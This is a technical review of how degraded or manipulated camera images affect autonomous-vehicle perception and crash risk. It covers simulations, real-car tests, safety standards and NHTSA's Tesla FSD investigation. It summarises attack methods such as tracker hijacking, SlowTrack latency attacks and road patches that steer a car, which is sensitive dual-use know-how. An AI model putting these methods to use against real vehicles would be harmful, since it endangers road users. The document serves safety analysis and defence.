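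$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v\,t}{3.6} + \frac{v^2}{250 f}$$

where *v* is the speed in km/h, *t* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second, the result is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. They used 25.55 metres as the deadline in all the simulations.

Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors on each frame: two versions of YOLO, two of DETR and a faster relative of DETR. They averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting anything below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the deadline and stay there. They also recorded how much the detectors disagreed. Disagreement can indicate a problem, but agreement doesn't prove safety because all five may miss the stop sign together.

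The first 972 scenarios combined four levels of obstruction with three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height. Fog and a low sun degraded the network's performance the most. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, more obstacles, and graffiti, patches and other changes to the sign. Many scenarios caused no problem, but the paper mainly describes severe cases and doesn't give the overall failure rate.

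In three of those cases, someone had changed the contrast, texture and colour of the sign:

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Recovers to 0.75 at about |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, high sun | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Glare, sun ahead | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The network's confidence was also unstable. In clear weather it dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, climbed to 0.70 at 22.55 metres and fell again to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. With glare it reached 0.82 at 19.55 metres, then halved over the next 3 metres.

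Glare made no difference at the deadline, but this is weak evidence about real glare because the simulated sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting that Vassilev and colleagues treat as night elsewhere. Fog coincided with a large drop in confidence at the deadline, but confidence recovered earlier than in clear weather, so even these three cases show no consistent pattern.

Testing whether the alteration and the fog compound also requires the result for a normal sign in the same fog, which none of the published cases provides. Suppose a normal sign in clear weather scores 0.90 at the deadline. The alteration then lowers the score by 0.50, to 0.40, and fog lowers it by another 0.38, to 0.02. If fog alone also lowers a normal sign's score by 0.38, to 0.52, the two effects add up. If a normal sign scores higher than 0.52 in fog, they compound. If it scores 0.02, fog alone explains the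 low score and the alteration contributes nothing to it.

The cases with a parked ambulance partly covering the sign are easier to compare. In clear weather, confidence was near zero at the deadline and reached 0.75 only at 13.55 metres. Night-time rain delayed this to about 12.5 metres, and a mixture of cloud, rain, fog and darkness delayed it to 11 or 12 metres. The ambulance alone caused the failure, and bad weather added only 1 to 2.5 metres to the delay, or less than 0.2 seconds.

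Disturbances are most likely to compound when each is too weak to cause an error alone. Suppose a linear detector has a threshold of 1, a sign contributes 3 to the score, and a pattern printed on the sign subtracts 1.2. The score is 1.8, so the detector still finds the sign. Fog that leaves 35 percent of the contrast, as in the earlier example, lowers a normal sign's score to 1.05, which is still above the threshold, but lowers the altered sign's score to 0.63, so the detector misses it. If a disturbance on the lens subtracts the 1.2 instead, fog weakens only the sign's contribution, and the score falls below zero. Bad conditions can also weaken an attack, for instance when shot noise in the dark hides a printed pattern.

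The simulations have other limits. CARLA's weather is simplified and its images have no motion blur. The detectors were trained on general photographs, not on the recordings a carmaker would use. Averaging five detectors is also a strict test, because an average of 0.40 could mean that two detected the sign with full confidence and three missed it. A car using either of those two would have detected the sign.

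Vassilev and colleagues also made two runs with a real car, with a person partly blocking an ordinary stop sign. At 10 mph, confidence stayed high from 28 to 12 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until after the 19-metre deadline for stopping. These runs confirm that the instability also occurs outside the simulator, but neither included an altered sign or bad weather.

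Rain adds a danger that the confidence scores don't measure. Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road deadline in heavy rain, although by their own formula the car could then need about 51 metres to stop. In the rainy daytime case with the ambulance, the detectors reached high confidence at 11 or 12 metres, which was about 14 metres too late to stop on a dry road and nearly 40 metres too late on a wet one.

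## When a perception error becomes unsafe driving

The argument's fourth premise is that an error in the network's output lasts long enough to change how the car drives. How long the error must last depends on the car's speed, the road and the distance to the hazard.

In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 35 metres ahead, suppose the car normally needs 0.3 seconds from the first image of the pedestrian until the brakes engage. On a dry road it then stops about 17 metres short, a distance it would cover in 1.2 seconds at full speed. The perception module can miss the pedestrian completely for that long without causing a collision. If the miss lasts longer, the impact speed is

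$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,\big[D - v\,(t_{\text{lat}} + t_{\text{miss}})\big]}$$

where *v* is the car's initial speed, *a* its deceleration, *D* the distance to the pedestrian, *t*<sub>lat</sub> the normal latency and *t*<sub>miss</sub> the duration of the miss.

| Pedestrian missed for | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Slippery road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.03 s) | Stops 16.6 m short | Stops 6.3 m short |
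| 0.5 s | Stops 10.1 m short | Impact at 5 km/h |
| 1.0 s | Stops 3.2 m short | Impact at 27 km/h |
| 1.5 s | Impact at 26 km/h | Impact at 38 km/h |
| 2.0 s | Impact at 44 km/h | Impact at 47 km/h |

One lost frame hardly matters here, but the impact speed rises steeply past the limit. On the dry road, failing to detect the pedestrian for a tenth of a second too long leads to an impact at 16 km/h. The margin also depends heavily on distance. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead instead of 35, the car can lose only four frames and still avoid a collision.

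### What tracking hides

Most detection errors last only a few frames, and the tracker can hide many of them. It predicts where each known object should be in the next frame and matches the new boxes to those predictions. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two rules that such trackers share. They accept a new object only after the detector has found it in *H* consecutive frames, and they delete a known object only after the detector has missed it for *R* consecutive frames.

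Suppose the tracker forgets a pedestrian only after *R* = 30 consecutive missed frames, or one second. If an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of hiding the pedestrian in each frame, its chance of succeeding in all 30 is 4 percent. If it has a 98 percent chance in each frame, that rises to 55 percent. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that attacks on detection need a success rate of over 98 percent to affect tracking, which no attack achieved at the time.

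A tracker can keep an object in memory without reporting it to the planner. The trackers that Ma and colleagues describe report only the objects currently matched to a detected box. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian disappears from the planner's input, though the tracker can resume the track as soon as the detector finds the pedestrian again. Other systems also report the predicted positions of objects that are temporarily missing.

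The pedestrian in the example has only just come into view, so the tracker has nothing to remember. Here the first rule can make matters worse. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability *q*, the average number of frames before it has done so *H* times in a row is

$$\frac{1 - q^H}{(1 - q)\,q^H}$$

With *H* = 3, this is about 4 frames if *q* is 0.9 and 14 frames if it is 0.5. If *q* is 0.3, it is 51 frames, or 1.7 seconds, which is longer than the car can safely wait, even though the detector has found the pedestrian many times by then. Long gaps in detection are probably more common than the formula predicts, because mud and glare tend to affect many frames in a row.

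### Using the tracker against the car

Jia and colleagues developed an attack called tracker hijacking, which exploits the tracker's memory. A few displaced boxes can give the tracker a false velocity for an object. If an attack shifts the box around the pedestrian at 35 metres by 5 pixels in each of three frames, the pedestrian seems to move sideways at 3.8 metres a second. A tracker that fully trusted those boxes would place the pedestrian outside the car's lane one second later. On recorded driving scenes, hijacking attacks lasting three frames on average succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with at most 25 percent for attacks aimed only at detection.

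A hijacked track doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Once the attack stops, the detector finds the real pedestrian again, and with *H* = 3 the tracker accepts that person as a new object after a tenth of a second. The reverse attack may have a longer effect. If it drags a parked car's track into the road, a system that acts on predicted positions could brake for a phantom obstacle for up to a second.

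SlowTrack leaves the pedestrian detectable but delays the result. Detectors usually cap the number of boxes they pass on, which limits how much extra work an attacker can create per frame. Ma and colleagues get around the cap by placing false boxes in one region of the image after another. The tracker can't match them to known objects, so it stores them as new ones, and each group reappears shortly before the tracker would delete it. With a cap of *N* boxes, the tracker may have to compare *N* new boxes with up to *R* × *N* stored objects in every frame.

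The attack raised the processing time per frame from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082 milliseconds for one common combination of detector and tracker. An older attack that only flooded the detector raised it to 411 milliseconds. In the pedestrian example, an extra 1.06 seconds uses up 14.7 of the 17 spare metres on the dry road. If the software processes one frame at a time and the pedestrian steps out just after the software has started on a frame, the delay roughly doubles and the car hits the pedestrian at 48 km/h.

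Ma and colleagues fed such delays into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. The simulated car crashed in 95 percent of runs on average across two scenarios, a car changing lanes and a junction with a stop sign. It crashed in about 30 percent of runs with older latency attacks and in none without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70 percent, but the detailed results support 95.

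The attacker must know the detector's internals and alter successive frames, so the data-access objection applies. A printed patch would avoid the need for data access. A digitally inserted patch caused similar delays, but Ma and colleagues leave open whether the attack works in the physical world. Software could cap the delay by limiting the total number of tracks, but this might discard real objects.

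### Patches that steer the car

An error can also steer the car off course without hiding any object. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind on automated lane centring, using a patch on the road surface. With the 2-degree lane error from the earlier example, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 110 km/h.

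A patch meant to steer a car out of its lane has to keep working as the car drifts. The drift changes the camera's angle to the patch, and undisturbed lane markings further ahead may guide the car back. The attacker therefore has to design the patch for the views that the drift produces.

An open-loop test runs the software on recorded video. It can't show how an error changes what the cameras see next, because the recording follows the original path however the software steers. In a closed-loop test, the system's driving does change what its cameras see, so errors can accumulate or correct themselves. Between them, three studies from 2026 used recordings, simulation and a real car.

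### Noise and fog in recorded scenes

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded scenes. The model plans a path of 64 points (waypoints) covering the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of its decision. The study corrupted the images from all cameras in eight ways and measured the average distance between the planned waypoints and the path the car actually took.

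| Condition | Mean error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – |
| Noise, 10 levels | 2.01 m | 18% |
| Noise, 30 levels | 2.07 m | 35% |
| Noise, 70 levels | 2.30 m | 53% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 m | 39% |
| Fog, about 500 m visibility | 2.06 m | 17% |
| Fog, about 100 m visibility | 2.09 m | 34% |

The mildest noise had no statistically significant effect on the error. Noise of 30 levels, as in the earlier example of a hot sensor at night, added 7 centimetres. The heaviest noise added 30 centimetres on average and 36 in scenes with a stop signal.

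Priyadershi and Frtunikj also compared each path with the one the model planned from clean images. Under the heaviest noise, the deviation exceeded 5 metres in 70.6 percent of scenes, which they call "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". But their formula combines the deviations at all 64 waypoints into a single number:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} \|\Delta_t\|^2}$$

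where Δ*ₜ* is the difference between the two paths at waypoint *t*. A total of 5 metres corresponds to 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres per waypoint on a root-mean-square basis. If the paths drift apart steadily, they are 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds, less than a third of a lane. Some of that may be along the road, because the model plans to drive slightly faster or slower. The 5-metre threshold is therefore far too low to indicate that a car has left its lane, let alone crossed several.

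Some scenes went well beyond the threshold. When the explanation changed, the combined deviation averaged 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 per waypoint, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. In one scene, noise changed the explanation from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to driving on because nothing needed attention. Such an error could be serious, but the deviation alone isn't enough to tell whether a collision would follow.

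Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose treating a change in the explanation as a warning. With the mildest noise, this would have caught 79 percent of the scenes above the 5-metre threshold and raised false alarms in 4 percent of the others. With the heaviest noise, it would have caught 63 percent and raised false alarms in 27 percent. A car on the road has no clean image to compare against, so they suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but they haven't tested this.

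Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tried six standard filters, including smoothing and JPEG compression, and none improved the planned paths significantly. Filtering reduced very large deviations and increased small ones. They attribute the increase to the smoothing, but the pattern may be partly statistical, because cases selected for extreme values tend to be less extreme when anything about the test changes.

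The tests can't show whether the model would have corrected its errors as it drove on. The noise was also synthetic, and each scene took 8 to 15 seconds to process, far too slow to steer a car.

### Attacks on simulated cars

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end driving systems in CARLA and let the errors accumulate over a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. Both systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, combine cameras with other sensors, but the attacks altered only the camera images. One attack imitated the blur that sound can cause in a stabilised camera, and another imitated the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference. The third created ghost objects by changing pixel values by at most 4 or 8 levels.

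The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, and running a red light by 0.7. The blur attack had the clearest effect:

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| 1 in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

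With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights, and scored more than 99 percent lower. Blurring one frame in 11, about twice a second, led to two collisions. A tracker would probably bridge such brief gaps, but an end-to-end system may not have one.

The other attacks gave erratic results. Transfuser scored a perfect 100 with severe coloured strips in one frame out of four, but 21.6 with strips in one frame out of 11. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its attacked runs, but scored lower without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues report no repeat runs, and note that small changes early in a simulation can alter later traffic. A difference of one or two collisions could therefore be chance. The collapse under continuous blur is much harder to explain by chance, particularly since it affected both systems.

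A system can also score very low without crashing. With severe strips in every frame, Transfuser scored 0.26 because it got stuck after about 3 metres, with no recorded infraction.

Sahu and colleagues also built a small neural network to detect the attacks. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and each camera's current frame with its previous one, on the assumption that an attack disturbs the agreement between them. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

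This perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch other attacks, because it was trained on the same three. The tests didn't include mud, rain, or an attacker who tried to evade it. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but its true false alarm rate could still be up to about 0.17 percent, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

An attack in a simulator can also take more time than it would have on the road. Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025) tested one white-box and one black-box attack that alter camera images digitally in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*. The attacks raised collision rates from 12 to over 60 percent in town and from 3 to over 95 percent on motorways. But even the fastest attack would have to run at least 60 times faster to keep up with a real car.

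### Which errors cause the most crashes

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) bypassed the camera and altered the list of objects that the driving software received, to isolate the effect of different errors. In 18,356 simulated runs, a car had to cross a street through a gap between five vehicles that had the right of way. About 1 percent of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision.

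Hiding a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and adding a phantom one multiplied them by 2.2. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic.

Lasting errors multiplied the odds by 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3. The figure for lasting errors is probably too low because only about 18 percent of the runs in that group contained an error. The program made one random draw at the start of each run to determine whether to introduce one, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent.

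The results for near misses are less convincing. On average, the closest distance to another vehicle was 1.6 metres shorter in the runs with error injection. The reduction was just as large when the probability of an error was only 1 percent, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds don't have this problem, because they rose only at probabilities of 10 percent or more, but they apply only to one junction and a simple control program.

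### Corrupted images on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street. They first applied 72 disturbances, 41 for the camera and 31 for lidar, to recordings. They then checked whether the car's computers could generate the disturbances fast enough, and finally drove with those that passed.

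The camera system was a small end-to-end network that controlled only the steering. The car drove at 20 km/h on a street with parked cars and no lane markings. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested each disturbance at the strongest of five levels first and tried weaker levels only if the car failed, for example by leaving its path or hitting a parked car.

Of the 36 camera disturbances tested on the road, 15 made the car fail at one or more strengths, while the other 21 caused no failures even at full strength. The second column of the table gives the squared change in the steering command on recorded images, averaged over all five strengths.

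| Disturbance | Steering error on recordings | On the car at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed |
| Defocus | 0.15 | Completed the route |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Completed the route |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Failed |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.10 | Failed |

The last three had the same average error on recordings but different results on the road. The car also completed the route with two other kinds of random noise, impulse and speckle. Simulated fog and photon shot noise took too long to compute to be tested on the road.

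The modular lidar system also produced surprising results. One kind of noise left 96 percent of its detections intact on recordings, but the car failed at all three noise strengths. In the lidar runs, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly disappear and reappear from frame to frame, which they suspect disrupted the planning.

The camera network was then retrained using corrupted copies of its training images and compared with the original under real conditions, with three runs each.

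| Real condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun or glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These are the most direct results on ordinary degradation, because the mud and the sun were real. They show that a bad image can make a real car fail without an attacker, and that training on fairly crude synthetic corruption can help prevent this. However, the original network finished the route with synthetic raindrops at full strength but never with real ones. Both networks drove the longer of two routes in the tests with real drops, so the route may explain part of the difference between synthetic and real drops.

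Both networks were trained on the street where the tests took place. The original network was also far simpler than a commercial system, so its failures don't show how often production cars would fail. There were only 119 runs on the car across all the camera and lidar disturbances. Most combinations of disturbance and strength were tested only once, so some results might change if repeated.

### How well image-level accuracy predicts driving failure

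Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked camera disturbances by steering error on recordings and by failure rate on the road. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, so larger errors on recordings tended to go with more failures on the road. But none of the five worst combinations of disturbance and strength on recordings was among the five worst on the road.

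Detection accuracy can be even more misleading. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues attacked two stereo-camera detectors on 600 recorded scenes. A planner used the detected objects to plot a path to a point 15 metres ahead, and the researchers counted how often it found a collision-free path. The table gives detection precision for the easiest class of objects and planning results for staying in lane.

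| Detector and attack | Average precision | Safe paths |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9 | 95.8% |
| DSGN, faint pixel changes | 22.0 | 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.5 | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch at a random position | 53.2 | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the intended lane | 47.8 | 54.7% |

The pixel changes cut DSGN's precision by more than two thirds but had almost no effect on the planned paths. The patches had little effect on Stereo R-CNN's precision but a large effect on the planned paths. Zhang and colleagues explain that the pixel changes mostly created ghost objects at the roadside, which lower precision but don't block the car. A single ghost object in the lane barely affects precision but can leave the planner without a clear path.

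In most scenes where the planner no longer found a safe path, it found no path at all. With the patch in the intended lane, the share of scenes with any path fell from 96.4 to 57.5 percent, while the share of planned paths that led to a collision rose from 1.1 to 4.7 percent. In many of the scenes without a path, a real car might have stopped unnecessarily instead of crashing.

Image-level accuracy is a moderate predictor of driving failure at best. It can help identify disturbances worth testing on the road, but a disturbance can be unsafe despite a small loss of accuracy, or cause no crash despite a large one. Average precision counts a missed car in a side street as much as a missed pedestrian in the car's path, and it doesn't distinguish 30 misses scattered over a minute from 30 in a row. A better measure would be the longest time the system misses an object in its path, compared with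 how long it can miss one at that speed and distance and still avoid a crash.

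## How much accident risk this adds on public roads

Mud on the windscreen and a low sun made the Volkswagen test car fail on a real street. The number of accidents that degraded or manipulated camera images add depends on how often they coincide with a hazard and, for attacks, also on how often someone attempts one. Crash records contain only part of this information, and the methods for rating risk from attacks differ from those for sensor degradation.

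### Rating accidents and attacks

The usual measure of accidental risk combines frequency with severity. In its simplest form, it adds up the possible events:

$$R = \sum_i f_i\, s_i$$

where *fᵢ* is how often event *i* happens per hour of driving and *sᵢ* is how much harm it does. Suppose an engineer counts a dented bumper as 1 unit of harm and a death as 1,000. If glare causes a dented bumper once in a million hours and a death once in 100 million, the deaths contribute ten times as much risk, although they are 100 times rarer.

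The frequency of attacks is hard to estimate because it depends on what people decide to do. A method that nobody used last year may become common once someone publishes a cheap version. Security engineers therefore usually combine an attack's feasibility with its impact, meaning the harm it would do if it succeeded. In one method from the standard ISO/SAE 21434, feasibility depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. For example, an attacker must touch the car to put a film on the lens, while a laser timed to a rolling shutter requires more expertise but works from 40 metres away. The combined rating helps a manufacturer decide which threats to deal with first, but it can't be added to a crash rate because it isn't a probability.

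Four documents cover most of this ground:

| Document | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as designed but not well enough | Find the conditions that cause trouble, set a limit for the remaining risk, test against it, keep monitoring |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks on a car's electronics | Rate each threat's impact and feasibility, then decide how to treat it |
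| UN Regulation 155 (in force 2021) | Cybersecurity as a condition of approval | Run a certified security management system, cover suppliers, report to the authority at least once a year |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in AI components | Set safety requirements for the AI, control its training data, build a safety argument, monitor it in use |

None of them sets a maximum crash rate for bad camera images. ISO 21448 leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify a limit, for example by comparison with human drivers. Under the standard, sun glare would count as a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a system even when no part is broken. The manufacturer also has to search for triggering conditions it hasn't thought of yet.

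ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. A printed patch is hard to assign to either standard because it exploits the same kind of weakness that a shadow can trigger by accident, but someone places it deliberately and without touching the car's electronics. A company with separate safety and security teams could end up with neither testing for it.

The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Regulation 155 is binding in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum aimed to adopt a regulation on automated driving systems, covering Level 3 and above, in June 2026. The planned regulation would require a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring of cars in service. Even if adopted on schedule, it would probably not have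 come into force by December 2026, because Regulation 155 took about seven months to do so after its adoption in June 2020. Supervised systems such as Tesla's fall under a separate regulation on driver assistance.

### A chain of assumed numbers

A crash caused by a degraded image requires several things to go wrong together. The expected number of crashes per hour is

$$\lambda = p_{\text{degraded}} \times p_{\text{unnoticed}} \times c \times p_{\text{fails}} \times p_{\text{no recovery}}$$

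where *c* is the number of conflicts per hour. A conflict here is a situation in which the car will hit something unless it brakes or steers. The values below are invented, and serve only to show how the terms combine.

| Term | Chance degradation | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving hours with a degraded image | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of those hours in which the car doesn't notice | 0.1 | 1 |
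| Conflicts | 0.01 per hour | 1 per attempt |
| Share of conflicts in which perception fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of failures from which nobody recovers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Crashes | 2 in 10 million hours | 0.02 per attempt |

Camera degradation that occurs by chance causes one crash every 5 million hours of driving. An attacker who waits for a conflict and evades the car's degradation detection sets the first three terms to 1 and causes a crash in one of every 50 attempts. A single attempt therefore carries as much crash risk as chance degradation does over 100,000 hours of driving, which is more than 11 years without a break.

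The whole difference comes from timing and evasion, since the attack in this example is no more likely than mud to make the network err. Some improvements therefore help against only attacks or only accidental degradation. If better degradation detection halves the second term, it also halves the number of accidental crashes, but it doesn't prevent crashes caused by an attacker who still evades it. Better perception in degraded images helps in both cases.

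Attacks with a high crash risk per attempt may still cause few crashes in total if attempts are rare. If a million cars each drove 300 hours a year, chance camera degradation would cause 60 crashes a year. Attackers would have to make 3,000 attempts a year to cause as many.

The result is also very uncertain. If each of the five values could be three times too high or too low, the crash rate could be up to 243 times higher or lower than the central estimate, which gives a range of 0.8 to about 50,000 crashes per billion hours. The five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, the typical combined error is a factor of 3<sup>√5</sup>, or about 12.

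Multiplying these values is valid only if each one is conditional on the ones before it. Low sun, for example, can hide a pedestrian from the camera and the driver at the same time, and may make conflicts more common because it also dazzles other drivers. If conflicts are three times as frequent in low sun, perception fails in 30% of them, and nobody recovers in half of those failures, the rate rises from 2 to 45 per 10 million hours. Multiplying values from separate studies of average driving would miss this increase.

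The chain also counts some crashes that would have happened without the degradation. If perception would have failed in 0.01 of the same conflicts with a clean image, the degradation accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.1, and the added risk is 1.8 in 10 million hours. The chain leaves out crash severity and crashes caused by unnecessary braking.

For attacks, the figure of 0.02 assumes perfect timing and evasion. If each works half the time, the chance of a crash falls to 0.005. A disturbance fitted to the network could raise the chance instead. With perfect timing and evasion but a perception failure rate of 0.9 instead of 0.1, it would be 0.18. The production cars resisted most published sign attacks, which suggests that such a high failure rate is hard to achieve without practising on the same model.

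Finally, degradation in the chain is either noticed or unnoticed, regardless of when the car warns its driver. A warning half a second before impact counts as noticed, even though the driver can do little in that time. Late warnings are central to the best-documented real case.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if it suspects a safety defect. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. Tesla had added a degradation detection function by software update when it began dropping radar in 2021. The alleged defect is that this function fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation therefore covers both whether the cameras can see through glare and whether the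 car can detect when they can't.

One of the crashes, on November 28, 2023, killed someone. Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection function the next day.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It had also added newer model years, which raised the number of cars covered from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) notes that the upgrade could give the agency grounds to seek a recall.

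In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This fits the argument that a bad image leads to a missed object and then a collision. But the agency's summary doesn't give the length of each miss or establish that a clear image would have prevented it.

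According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, it may only have given an earlier warning without preventing the crash. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the function. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

How early a warning must come depends mainly on speed. Suppose a driver needs 2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 110 km/h, the car travels 61 metres in that time and another 67 metres while braking hard on a dry road. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs the alert at least about 4.2 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. If the alert comes later, braking might still reduce the impact.

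In a letter dated July 2, 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA required Tesla to state how long its system takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passed between the last alert and each crash. The agency also asked for the number of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detection software.

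Several of NHTSA's requests concern whether the driver would recover from a failure. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why and what testing supported the change. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

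The deadline was August 12, and an incomplete response could bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. On August 6, NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 for eight of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These include the ones on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the strategy for keeping drivers engaged. The other 16, including mileage, were still due in August.

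Much of what Tesla tells NHTSA is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire reply, so no public version exists. Tesla's later *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on 8. NHTSA asked about these incidents, but they are not confirmed visibility crashes.

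Tesla publicly defends FSD by citing its overall safety. At the annual shareholder meeting in early December 2026, Musk said supervised FSD was seven times safer than purely manual driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026). Investigation EA26002 apparently remained open in early December, with no public sign of a recall or a closing decision. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article on a crash of October 13, described the investigation as continuing.

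In October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway at night and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. When the crash was first reported, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that flares, flashing lights or darkness had affected the cameras. If the driver's account is right, he could not have corrected an error, whatever caused it.

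### Missing crashes and missing miles

The count of nine could be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla in 2025 after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*).

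Most of the nine crashes became known through NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. A letter from US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) describes several weaknesses in crash data. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, and Tesla regularly redacts details of FSD crashes as confidential. The order covers crashes where the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but Tesla's safety statistics use a limit of 5 seconds. If a driver sees a hazard, switches FSD off and crashes 8 seconds later, the crash falls under the order, but Tesla's statistics don't count it as an FSD crash.

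Driver complaints don't supply the missing information. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for EA26002. Drivers easily notice sudden braking, but they may never learn that a camera was performing poorly.

NHTSA's definition of poor visibility covers only conditions that the car can't clear, and the agency notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. A crash on an unlit but otherwise clear road might therefore not count, even if shot noise contributed to it. Conversely, some of the nine crashes might have happened even with a perfect camera image, since human drivers also crash in fog and low sun.

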